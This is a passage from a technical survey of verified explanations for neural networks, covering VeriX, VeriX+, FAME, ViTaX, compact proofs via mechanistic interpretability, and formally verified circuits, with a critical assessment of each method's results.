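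They then refitted the output layer to use few features. Accuracy fell only to 72%. The network now reached 70% with the top ten features alone and 11% with only the rest. Refitting also helped people predict the network's scores. When shown five features of an unnamed class, annotators picked the image that the network scored highest for that class 63% of the time, compared with 36% for the ordinary output layer and 33% for guessing. Banerjee and colleagues tested no human readers. An engineer could combine the two methods by refitting the output layer first and then verifying the refitted network, so that the short list of features describes the network that actually runs.

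### Which pixels the features depend on

People can't interpret a list of six neurons on its own, so Banerjee and colleagues draw a heat map for each neuron. In the 2023 version, the map shows how much a small change in each pixel changes the neuron's value, averaged over 100 random images from the verified region. This average is a statistical estimate and, unlike the range [l, u], is not guaranteed to hold for the other images in the region.

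They compared the maps of the top-ranked feature across training methods:

- With standard training, the feature reacts to parts of the digit or object, but also to many background pixels.
- With adversarial training, it reacts to fewer background pixels.
- With certified training, it ignores almost all of the background, but also some meaningful parts of the object.
- With combined training, it ignores the background and keeps more of the object.

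The differences between standard, certified and combined training also appeared when the networks had the same architecture. Training against larger disturbances made the top feature depend on fewer pixels.

Two networks can therefore receive the same verdict for the same picture and ε even though the neurons that contribute most to their proofs react to different parts of the picture. Banerjee and colleagues suggest using the maps to choose between networks that are about equally robust. This is sensible because a network that reacts to the background may fail when the background changes by more than ε. But they did not test whether the maps predict such failures.

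The evidence for the comparison is also fairly weak. Banerjee and colleagues judged the maps by eye on representative images, without scoring them. They count every background pixel as spurious, which is doubtful for digits. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly by the gaps on its left side, so a network that ignored those empty pixels could not tell the two apart. In 2024 they reported an exception for SABR, a newer certified training method. Its maps were clear on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, possibly because the training had restricted the MNIST network too much.

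The proof may have little effect on how the maps look. It helps to select the neuron and sets the region, but the region is so small that the average gradient over it will usually be close to the neuron's gradient at the original picture. Robust image classifiers often have gradients that look meaningful to people anyway. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) argue that this is because the classifiers are less sensitive to changes that make an image unrealistic than to changes that keep it realistic. They distinguish weak robustness, robustness close to that of an ideal classifier, and excessive robustness. These three levels resemble, in order, the maps for standard training, for adversarial and combined training, and for certified training. If this explanation is right, the maps show a difference between the networks that would be visible without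 any proof. Drawing the same maps for neurons chosen by weight alone would test this.

The 2024 version replaces sampling with a calculation for verifiers whose limits are differentiable. It differentiates the midpoint of the neuron's range, (l + u)/2, with respect to εᵢ, the amount by which pixel i may change. As written, this formula can miss an important pixel. For example, if a neuron computes 2x, its range is [2x − 2ε, 2x + 2ε]. The midpoint is 2x for every ε, so the derivative is zero, although x alone determines the neuron's value. The formula may be a mistake, because the accompanying text describes a response to changes in the pixel itself, which would give a derivative of 2 in this example.

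## Explanations of single decisions that carry a proof

The heat maps that Banerjee and colleagues draw only estimate which pixels a neuron reacts to. A formal explanation makes a firmer claim about one decision. It lists input features that are sufficient to fix the decision, whatever permitted values the other features take. If a network labels a picture "2" and the explanation contains 100 of the picture's 784 pixels, then a verifier has proved that no permitted change to the other 684 can alter the label. (Hoarau and colleagues used the same idea for features inside the network.)

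Most popular explanation methods estimate how important each feature is without proving anything, so they can leave out something the decision depends on. In an example from Stanford Centaur's *VeriX* (2024), if a skin diagnosis changes with the patient's skin tone and the explanation leaves skin tone out, the explanation is wrong and may hide a bias in the network.

The simplest definition covers the whole input domain. A set S of features explains the decision c at the input v if the following holds for every input x:

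if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then the network decides c.

A set S of input features explains a decision if fixing their values guarantees that decision, whatever values the other features take. The explanation is minimal if removing any one feature from S would end that guarantee. Logicians call a minimal explanation of this kind "abductive".

In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) give an example in which this definition is too demanding. Their classifier takes three real numbers and outputs 1 when x1 is between 0 and 2 and 4·x1 is at least x2 + x3. At the input (1, 1, 1), the only explanation lists all three features, because x2 or x3 could otherwise be arbitrarily large. They therefore consider only inputs x within a distance ε of the input v. If the changes to the three features can total at most 1, fixing x1 is enough, because 4·x1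 is 4 and x2 + x3 cannot exceed 3.

With this limit, checking an explanation is the same as checking local robustness with some inputs held fixed. If the empty set is an explanation, the network is locally robust at v. Any verifier that lets the user fix individual inputs can therefore also produce explanations. Earlier tools, which worked over the whole domain, could handle networks with about 20 ReLUs. Huang and Marques-Silva used Marabou to explain decisions of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs.

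### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard method is the deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed at its actual value and goes through the features in some order. For each one it does the following:

1. It frees the feature, which can then take any permitted value, together with the features it freed earlier.
2. It asks the verifier whether the decision can now change.
3. If the decision cannot change, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again and keeps it in the explanation.

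The algorithm needs only one pass over the features. A feature it keeps can't become unnecessary later, because later steps only free more features, which gives the decision more ways to change.

As an example, let f = 2·x1 + x2 − x3, with each input between 0 and 1, and let the decision be positive when f exceeds 0. At the input (1, 1, 0), f is 3. The table shows the results for two different orders.

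| Order | Feature tested | Lowest possible f | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x2, x1 | x3 | 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 | Freed |
| | x2 | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 | Freed |
| | x1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Kept |
| x1, x2, x3 | x1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Freed |
| | x2 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | Kept |
| | x3 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | Kept |

The first order gives the explanation {x1} and the second gives {x2, x3}. Both are correct and minimal, although they have no feature in common. Calling either one "the" explanation of this decision is therefore misleading, because someone who sees only that one may conclude that the features it omits played no part.

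This could matter in an audit if f approves loans and x1 is an attribute the bank is not allowed to use. By freeing x1 first, the bank can give the auditor a proved, minimal explanation that doesn't mention x1. The proof is valid because this applicant would have received the loan whatever the value of x1. But for an applicant with x2 = 0 and x3 = 0, the decision depends on x1 alone.

An auditor could ask for every minimal explanation instead of one. Huang and Marques-Silva prove a relationship that makes it possible to list them. In the example, the smallest sets of features that can change the decision when they are free together are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. Every explanation has to fix at least one feature from each of these sets, so the only minimal explanations are {x1} and {x2, x3}. A full list may be practical for a loan form with a dozen fields. For a picture, the number of minimal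 explanations can be exponential in the number of pixels, and researchers usually compute just one.

### VeriX and the order of the pixels

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2023) applied the deletion algorithm to image classifiers and to a network for taxiing aircraft. Each free pixel may change by up to ε. Whenever VeriX has to keep a pixel, the verifier gives the user a counterexample to look at, which is an altered image that gets a different label. To choose the order, VeriX blacks out or inverts each pixel, measures how much the network's confidence changes, and frees the least sensitive pixels first.

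This method takes one round of verification per pixel, which is 784 rounds for an MNIST digit. The successor, VeriX+, needs far fewer. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made three main changes:

- For each pixel, bound propagation computes a lower limit on the score of the predicted label when only that pixel varies by up to ε. VeriX+ frees the pixels with the highest limits first.
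- The program tries to free half of the pixels in one query. If that fails, it splits the half again, and so on.
- Within each query, it checks the most likely wrong labels first, because one possible change of label is enough to settle the question.

The comparison of the two versions covered the first 100 test pictures of each dataset, except those for which the empty set was already an explanation. GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs. In the table, ε is 5% of the pixel range for MNIST and 1% for the others. FC networks connect every neuron to every neuron in the next layer, and CNNs are convolutional networks.

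| Network | VeriX, pixels | VeriX, seconds | VeriX+, pixels | VeriX+, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 187 | 92 | 180 | 28 |
| MNIST, CNN | 106 | 439 | 101 | 42 |
| GTSRB, FC | 529 | 615 | 334 | 150 |
| GTSRB, CNN | 569 | 1,898 | 356 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, FC | 589 | 438 | 466 | 239 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 665 | 1,617 | 554 | 371 |

Searching in batches is much faster than going pixel by pixel, and it gives the same explanation if the order is the same. The explanations are still long, covering about half of the 1,024 pixels in an average CIFAR-10 picture.

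People look at the shape an explanation's pixels form, so the number of pixels is a poor measure of how clear the explanation is. For one picture of a 30 mph sign, VeriX kept 276 pixels, many of them scattered over the background, while VeriX+ kept 117, mostly around the number. Wu and colleagues think the second explanation makes more sense, and most readers would probably agree. But both explanations concern the same network and picture, and both carry the same guarantee. The second is tidier because processing the pixels in a better order led the algorithm to a set that people find plausible, which does not show that the network ignores the background. Wu and colleagues leave studying how useful such explanations are to people for future work.

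The size of an explanation can also serve as a warning sign. On one MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the label was right and 399 when it was wrong. A simple classifier that used the explanation's size and the network's confidence told right labels from wrong ones 82% of the time on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB, compared with 50% for guessing. Size also helped detect images of a kind the network was not built for. When Wu and colleagues gave traffic signs to a digit classifier, ranking by size put a random digit and a random sign in the right order 98% of the time, which was better than ranking by confidence. This was an easy test, however, because traffic signs look nothing like handwritten digits. Computing an explanation also takes half a minute or more, whereas the network's confidence is available at once.

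### When the verifier runs out of time

The deletion algorithm requires the verifier to return a result for every query. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest keeping a feature whenever the verifier runs out of time. The resulting explanation is still correct, but it may not be minimal, because it may include features that are unnecessary but that the verifier could not prove unnecessary in time.

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) found that on larger networks, an explanation can consist entirely of pixels that have not been shown to be needed. They used a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs, trained to make robustness easier to prove, and gave the verifier 60 seconds per query. After four hours per MNIST digit, the average explanation contained 452 pixels. The verifier had proved the other 332 superfluous, but had found no counterexample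 to show that any of the 452 was needed.

Their remedy is to put undecided pixels in a separate group and let them keep varying while the algorithm tests the rest. The verifier then searches a larger region, where counterexamples are easier to find. The table gives averages over the first three test images of each dataset, with ε = 0.25 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Undecided pixels | With a counterexample | Without one | Hours per picture |
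|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Stay fixed | 0 | 452 | 4.0 |
| MNIST | Keep varying | 207 | 249 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Stay fixed | 0 | 731 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Keep varying | 467 | 266 | 1.8 |

De Palma and colleagues describe the pixels with counterexamples as the more important ones, but this grouping doesn't prove that those pixels are necessary. In the standard run on their example, a small network with nine inputs, the verifier proved that the eighth input could vary freely. The new run put the same input in the important group, because an undecided input was varying at the same time and the two together could change the decision. The grouping is still more informative than a single block of 452 pixels, as long as the reader knows what it means.

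The paper also describes FaVeX, a faster algorithm for both kinds of explanation. Successive queries differ by only one or a few pixels, so FaVeX starts each proof from the case splits of the previous one. If a quick search for a counterexample fails, FaVeX takes the nearest miss from the previous search and varies only the newly freed pixels. It also stops testing pixels in batches once a single pixel has failed, because by then most batches will fail too. On GTSRB, with a network of only 100 ReLUs, FaVeX took 30 seconds on average, compared with 477 seconds for VeriX+'s batches and 688 seconds for testing one pixel at a time. The gains were much smaller on the large networks, where reusing case splits hardly helped. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that about an hour per picture is too slow for many applications, and that these networks are small by practical standards.

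### Freeing many pixels at once

Testing every pixel separately, in parallel, and then freeing all those that pass is unsound. In the loan example, the decision stays positive if either x1 or x2 alone is free, but f can fall to 0 if both are.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels together, so nobody has to choose an order in which to free them. The linear relaxation that verifiers already compute gives an upper bound on how much each pixel can contribute to a wrong label's lead over the right one. A set of pixels is safe to free if the sum of their bounds fits within the right label's margin. In the loan example, the margin is 3, and the bounds for x1, x2 and x3 are 2, 1 and 1. Freeing x2 and x3 is safe because their bounds add up to 2. Adding x1 would bring the total to 4, so x1 stays in the explanation.

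When there are several wrong labels, each pixel uses up some of the margin for each label, and no label's total can exceed its margin. Finding the largest safe set is then a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. FAME repeatedly picks the pixel whose largest share of any label's margin is smallest. In one round, this took about a tenth as long as an exact solver, and the explanations were fewer than ten pixels longer on average.

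The costs are too high if the relaxation has to cover every pixel varying at once. FAME therefore computes them for regions in which only a limited number of pixels may differ from the original, frees the pixels it can, and recomputes the costs. The final explanation is minimal only with respect to the relaxation and may still contain superfluous pixels, which an optional run of VeriX+ removes. The table gives averages for pictures that were not already robust, at ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB.

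| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| MNIST, CNN | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| GTSRB, FC | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| GTSRB, CNN | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently gives smaller explanations than VeriX+, but on the fully connected GTSRB network they were larger. For that network, a single round also left only 243 pixels, fewer than the 333 left by repeated rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a procedure that is supposed to free more pixels in every round. The gain in speed is much clearer. FAME can also use a graphics processor, and it produced explanations for a residual network on CIFAR-10, a deeper type of network that exact methods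 cannot yet handle. (The figures for VeriX+ differ from those Wu and colleagues reported, so sizes are comparable only within one table.)

Boumazouza and colleagues treat a smaller explanation as strictly better, because the verifier already guarantees that every explanation is faithful to the network. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms. For a reader, though, a shorter explanation may be one of many that are equally valid, and the example of the sign with scattered background pixels suggests that the arrangement of the pixels matters at least as much as their number.

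### What the neighbourhood decides

A formal explanation also depends on ε. Let each input in the loan example move by at most ε from (1, 1, 0) while staying between 0 and 1. With everything free, the lowest value of f is 2(1 − ε) + (1 − ε) − ε = 3 − 4ε. The minimal explanations are then as follows:

- If ε is below 0.75, the lowest value is positive, so the explanation is empty.
- If ε is at least 0.75 but below 1, fixing any one of the three features is enough. The minimal explanations are {x1}, {x2} and {x3}.
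- If ε is 1, they are {x1} and {x2, x3}, as before.

The network, the input and the decision are the same in all three cases. An explanation therefore gives very little information unless it states ε, and a user who can choose ε can partly determine the explanation.

The empty explanations also show that the formal definition differs from what people usually mean by "why". After adversarial training by Wu and colleagues, one MNIST network was robust at ε = 5% on 52% of the pictures it labelled correctly, compared with 4% for the ordinary network. For the pictures on which it was robust, the formal answer to "Why is this a 7?" is that no particular pixel has to stay fixed. That is true, and robustness is a good property, but the answer only explains why the label survives changes of a given size. It doesn't explain why the network labelled the picture "7" in the first place. A network that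 labelled every picture "7" would also get an empty explanation every time.

A small ε makes the guarantee easy to overstate. For an average GTSRB picture, VeriX+ kept 334 pixels and proved that the decision stays the same when each of the other 690 or so changes by up to 1% of its range. This doesn't show that those pixels are irrelevant, because the proof doesn't cover larger changes, such as a sticker on the sign or a shadow across it.

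A large ε has the opposite problem. The free pixels can then form images that no camera would produce, and the algorithm may keep a pixel in the explanation only because of a counterexample made of noise. The same happens with tabular data when the verifier checks impossible inputs, such as a four-year-old with a mortgage. Researchers have proposed adding domain constraints, which limit the verifier to inputs that can really occur. In the loan example, suppose that x3 is a part of x1, so it can never exceed x1. Then f is at least x1 + x2, and fixing x2 = 1 is enough to keep it positive. The explanation shrinks from {x2, x3} to {x2}, because x3 was needed only to rule out applicants who could not exist.

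This works well when someone can write down the constraints, as with credit records or the ACAS Xu inputs. For photographs, the embedding gap is again a problem. A learned model of realistic images could replace the constraints, but the proof would then depend on that model.

### Explanations aimed at one dangerous mistake

Engineers usually worry about some wrong labels more than others. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that mistaking a stop sign for "60 km/h" is far more dangerous than mistaking it for "no passing". VeriX has to rule out every wrong label, so a close but harmless one may determine its explanation.

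In ViTaX, the user names the dangerous label, and the program ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects that label's score. Starting from the top of the ranking, it then looks for the longest list of pixels that can all vary by ε without the dangerous label's score reaching the correct label's. A binary search finds the cut-off in about ten verifier calls for an MNIST digit. On average, ViTaX highlighted 121 pixels in 12 seconds on MNIST and 31 pixels in 47 seconds on GTSRB. VeriX kept 472 pixels in 700 seconds on MNIST and 765 pixels in 1,536 seconds on GTSRB. The areas ViTaX highlights can be intuitive. For a "straight ahead" sign with "turn right" as the dangerous label, they lie beside the arrow's shaft, where the head of a right-turn arrow would be.

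The sizes are not comparable, however, because the highlighted pixels have opposite meanings. VeriX highlights the pixels that must stay fixed, so a small explanation means that a lot can change safely. ViTaX highlights the pixels that may change while all the others stay fixed, so a small set means that the verifier has proved little. On MNIST, VeriX's 472 fixed pixels leave 312 free, against 121 for ViTaX. (ViTaX frees the most sensitive pixels, which is harder per pixel.)

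Wang and colleagues nevertheless count fewer pixels as better. In a comparison of verifiers on a small network, an exact one proved the property for 130 pixels on average and a coarser one for 111. They suggest that the coarser verifier may have found a more critical set. A simpler reading is that it proved less, and by this measure a verifier that never proved anything would score best.

Fixing the set that ViTaX returns does not guarantee the decision, so the set is also not an explanation in the sense defined above. Wang and colleagues tested this by keeping the highlighted pixels fixed and replacing the rest with pixels from pictures of the dangerous class. On GTSRB, the label changed to the dangerous one in 30% of the trials. The proof also covers only the named label, so a third label could still score higher than the correct one.

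Naming a dangerous label is still a good idea, and it doesn't require reversing the meaning of the pixels. The deletion algorithm could use the verifier to check only whether the stop sign can be classified as "60 km/h". Any set of pixels that is sufficient against every wrong label is also sufficient against that one, so the explanation could often be shorter, and it would still list pixels that are enough to prevent that mistake.

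## Shortening proofs by understanding the network's internals

The methods described so far begin with a verifier and try to extract an explanation from its work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, began with the explanation instead. They worked out how a network computes its answers, then used that account to write what they call a compact proof, which takes much less computation to check than a proof that treats the network as a black box.

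Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to describe the algorithm a trained network's weights carry out. A circuit is a part of a network, such as a few neurons and the connections between them, that does one identifiable job. Researchers usually test descriptions of the algorithm by switching off parts of the network and observing what changes. These experiments cover only the inputs tested, and two incompatible descriptions can pass the same experiments.

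A compact proof gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy, for example that it is right on at least 95% of all possible inputs, whereas a verifier shows that a property holds for every input in a set.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

In the Max-of-K task, a network receives K whole numbers and must output the largest. Gross and colleagues mostly used K = 4 and numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

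Each network is about the simplest possible transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It has one layer, one attention head and no ReLU neurons. The head gives the four numbers positive weights that add up to 1, then uses these weights to average the numbers' contributions to the 64 output scores. A direct path adds a contribution from the last number.

The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it gives weight to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so in the list 10, 30, 50, 20 nearly all the weight falls on 50. The order of the numbers and the direct path hardly affect the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 of the inputs contain nothing larger than 6.

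Each proof combines a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights with a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. If the account of the network's mechanism is wrong, the program therefore returns a low bound rather than a false one. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

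### From 16.8 million inputs to 179,000 cases

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and costs about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion.

A cheaper proof uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average. Take one wrong answer, say 30 when the largest number is 50. Let aᵢ be the weight of the i-th number before scaling, and vᵢ the amount by which its contribution favours 50 over 30. (The direct path adds the same constant to every vᵢ.) The network prefers 50 exactly when the sum of aᵢ·vᵢ is positive, because scaling the weights does not change the sign. With invented round numbers, suppose that a·v is 2,000 for the number 50, −50 for the number 30, and 0 for 10 and 20:

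| Input | Sum |
|---|---|
| 50, 30, 30, 20 | 2,000 − 50 − 50 + 0 = 1,900 |
| 50, 10, 10, 20 | 2,000 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2,000 |
| 50, 10, 30, 20 | 2,000 + 0 − 50 + 0 = 1,950 |

The third sum is the average of the first two, so if the network is right on the first two inputs, it must also be right on the third. The same reasoning holds for every wrong answer. The proof therefore only has to check simplified inputs, in which every number before the last is either the maximum or a copy of one other number. It assumes the worst possible order, so each case is determined by the maximum, the last number, the other number and how many copies of it there are. This leaves about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million inputs for K = 4, and about 1.6 million instead of 10³⁶ for K = 20.

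This proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. Gross and colleagues call it cubic because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible values. The bound is lower than the true accuracy because if a simplified input fails in its worst order, every input that relies on it is counted as a failure. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross pointed out that this step only requires knowing that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number. Everything else can be treated as error.

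The sub-cubic proofs use more of the mechanism. Numbers well below the maximum get very little weight, so the program can treat them together and assume the worst contribution any of them could make. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest, the program counts the network's answer as wrong.

Taking worst cases separately can lose a lot of accuracy, as it does in interval arithmetic. For example, if y is 0 or 10 and z is 0 or 1, the lowest value of (−y) + (y + z) is 0. Minimizing the two brackets separately gives −10 + 0 = −10, because the first is lowest at y = 10 and the second at y = 0. Moving the second bracket's average over z, which is y + 0.5, into the first bracket fixes this. The first bracket becomes −y + y + 0.5 = 0.5 and the second becomes z − 0.5, which is at least −0.5, so the total is at least 0. This trick raised the average bound from 35% to 70%.

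| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Weighted averaging; order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, small numbers get little weight | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention | Also, weight depends almost only on a number's size | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank attention, cheapest error estimate | The same | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

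The 102 strategies were brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. For networks this small, the low-rank variants need at least as much computation as the ordinary sub-cubic proof and give weaker bounds. The computation they need grows more slowly with network size, so they would be more efficient only in larger networks.

The gain over brute force is clearest for longer lists. For K = 20, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof finished in under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average. It guaranteed 94.1% for K = 5 and 91.4% for K = 10.

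### Structureless errors

The head's weights come from a product of four matrices, and almost all of that product lies in one direction, which encodes the size of a number. The account of the mechanism leaves out the rest, which looks random. Networks work just as well without it, but a proof has to show that it does no harm on any input.

Bounding terms by their sizes alone loosens a guarantee surprisingly fast. If 100 terms are each either +0.01 or −0.01 with no pattern, most of them cancel and their sum is typically about 0.1. A proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a sum of 1. Suppose the next layer multiplies each of 100 such sums by +0.1 or −0.1, again with no pattern, and adds the results. The true total is again about 0.1, but the guaranteed limit is 100 × 1 × 0.1 = 10. The limit is therefore ten times too large after one layer and a hundred times too large after two.

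Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors and consider them the main obstacle to compact proofs. The conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) give figures for the attention calculation. Multiplying out the leftover matrices shows that two entries in the same row of the product differ by at most about 1.8. Multiplying only some of them takes less computation but raises this limit to 5.7. Working through the matrices one at a time takes the least computation but raises it to 97, which makes the bound on accuracy worthless.

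Filan asked why anyone should avoid multiplying four matrices. Gross agreed that it isn't that bad, even in large networks. The difficulty comes when there are nonlinear functions between the matrices, as in nearly every useful network. The proof then has to cover all the ways those functions could respond, and the computation required approaches that of running the network on every input.

Some of the interfering values also belong to a circuit for another task, and setting them to zero would break that task. Such circuits usually interfere with each other very little, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles. But proving this for a particular set of directions requires comparing every pair, unless the directions follow a systematic arrangement.

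One remedy is to fine-tune the network to suppress the useless noise until a proof becomes possible. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that do this. Louis Jaburi, Ronak Mehta, Soufiane Noubir and Gross worked on the idea in "Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation", which was still forthcoming when Jaburi cited it in 2025. The approach resembles training image classifiers for provable robustness, and it has the same limitation that the proof applies only to the altered network, not to the original.

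The other remedy is to give up strict proof for the noisy part. Filan suggested calculating a random sample of the leftover entries and drawing a statistical conclusion from it. Gross thought this was promising but had not tried it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on Max-of-K, is looking for mathematical explanations that estimate typical behaviour instead of bounding the worst case. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long term, but values compact proofs as a step towards such explanations.

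### Deciding between two accounts of one network

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied compact proofs to a disagreement about how neural networks combine permutations. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to output the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. Two earlier groups had examined such networks and published different accounts of how they work, both supported by experiments.

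Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed. In their account, the network's score for answer z, given inputs x and y, depends only on the combination x⁻¹·z·y⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. For the correct answer z = x·y, this combination is always the rearrangement that leaves everything in place. An idealised network of this kind therefore treats all 14,400 pairs of inputs alike, so one run is enough to check whether it is right on all of them.

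The real network differs from the ideal one, so the program also calculates how far apart their scores can be. A pair counts as correct if the ideal network's margin is larger than this distance.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. For 45 of them, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, taking 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing. These failures identified networks that nobody yet understood. When the researchers inspected these networks, many did not fit the account. Some, for instance, lacked neurons that it requires.

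Wu and colleagues also wrote a proof based on one of the earlier accounts, which says that each neuron treats certain groups of permutations alike. The proof gave a bound of 0% for every network. As they acknowledge, this is weaker evidence against the account than it seems, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and a different translation might have given a better bound. The account also correctly describes the pattern in each neuron, but it doesn't explain how the neurons work together.

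The experiments that had supported this account could not settle the matter either. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the account could not be true, the results still supported it. A tight bound is therefore strong evidence for an account, but a useless bound does not show whether the account or the proof is at fault.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an ordinary verifier to check a circuit that a program has found. Programs for finding circuits usually start with the whole network and remove one component at a time. If the output changes by less than some tolerance δ on a sample of inputs, the component stays out. The remaining circuit matches the network on the sample but may not match it on slightly different inputs.

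Hadad and colleagues replace the sample with a proof. They prove two kinds of agreement:

- Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's for every input in a region, such as all small changes to a batch of pictures. The removed components stay fixed at a constant, usually zero.
- Patching robustness means that the outputs stay within δ for given pictures even when the removed components take any values that they could take in the full network somewhere in a region.

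A verifier normally analyses one network, so the full network and the circuit are joined into a single larger one. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input. For patching robustness, the full network receives an input that varies over the region, while the circuit receives the original picture. The full network also passes the values of the removed components to the circuit. In both cases, the verifier searches for an input that makes the two outputs differ by more than δ.

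The experiments used α,β-CROWN on image networks of the kind used in VNN-COMP. A component was one neuron for MNIST and one convolutional filter for the other datasets. TaxiNet, the fourth dataset, comes from a system for taxiing aircraft. The table gives results for input robustness, averaged over 100 batches.

| Dataset | Sampling: components | Sampling: robust circuits | Proof: components | Proof: seconds |
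|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

All of the circuits found with proofs were robust by construction, because the program removes a component only after the verifier has approved the removal. On average, they had only one to three more components than circuits that usually failed somewhere in the region. Sampling, however, took less than half a second. For patching robustness, the circuits from standard methods passed in 33–63% of cases, and the proved circuits were about the same size.

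Hadad and colleagues also examine what it means for a circuit to be minimal. Suppose a network adds up several parts, two of which cancel exactly. Removing either one alone breaks the circuit, so a program that tries removing one component at a time will keep both, even though removing them together would change nothing. This cannot happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that a combined check of input and patching robustness has this property under certain conditions, including that the patching region contains the input region. A single pass through the components then leaves a minimal circuit, as in the deletion algorithm for formal explanations, although a smaller one made of different components may still exist.

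These circuits do not shorten proofs, because each query concerns a network up to twice the size of the original and the program needs one query per component. The guarantee shows that these 19 filters are enough to reproduce the network's scores near certain pictures, but it does not explain what the filters do. An engineer who wants to know what filter 7 detects is no better off than with an activation pattern. The method is still useful, because anyone who studies the circuit knows that it reproduces the network's scores near those pictures.

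### Does a short proof show understanding?

Gross and colleagues argue that proof length and tightness together measure how well somebody understands a network. Even without understanding the network, one can shorten a proof by running the network on fewer inputs, but this loosens the bound. For example, getting the right answer on half of all possible inputs proves only that accuracy is at least 50%. An account of the mechanism has to give a better trade-off between length and tightness than this. They measure how much an account explains by counting the values that its proof still has to look up rather than derive. Brute force looks up 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs about 2¹⁴, and the sub-cubic ones 2¹² to 2¹³.

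Some evidence suggests that more accurate explanations of a network give tighter bounds. The low-rank proofs assume that the attention weights depend on a single direction, and the bounds were tighter for networks that came closer to meeting this assumption. Across all proof strategies, however, the relationship reverses, because the proofs that use the most understanding are also the most compressed and have the loosest bounds. A proof's length and the tightness of its bound therefore have to be judged together.

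Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, reach a favourable verdict by a different route. They collect the qualities that philosophers of science look for in a good explanation, such as accuracy, simplicity and being hard to adjust after the fact, and rate four interpretability methods on them. Compact proofs do well because they reward accuracy and simplicity directly, and because a useful bound generally requires an account of causes. They do less well at producing general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also regard the right measure of simplicity as an open question. (Jaburi is a co-author of the work on permutations, so this is not an outsider's assessment.)

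One weakness of the measure is that it depends partly on the skill of whoever writes the proof. In the Max-of-K results, the averaging trick doubled the bound while the number of unexplained values stayed at about 2¹³. The measure also ignores how hard a proof was to find. Gross explained to Filan that a proof may contain a complicated string, and the work of discovering it isn't counted as long as checking is quick. He sees this as an advantage, because an AI system that explains networks could be graded on its proofs and could not cheat. But the string might come from an optimisation that no person can follow, and the proof would then be short even though no one had understood the network.

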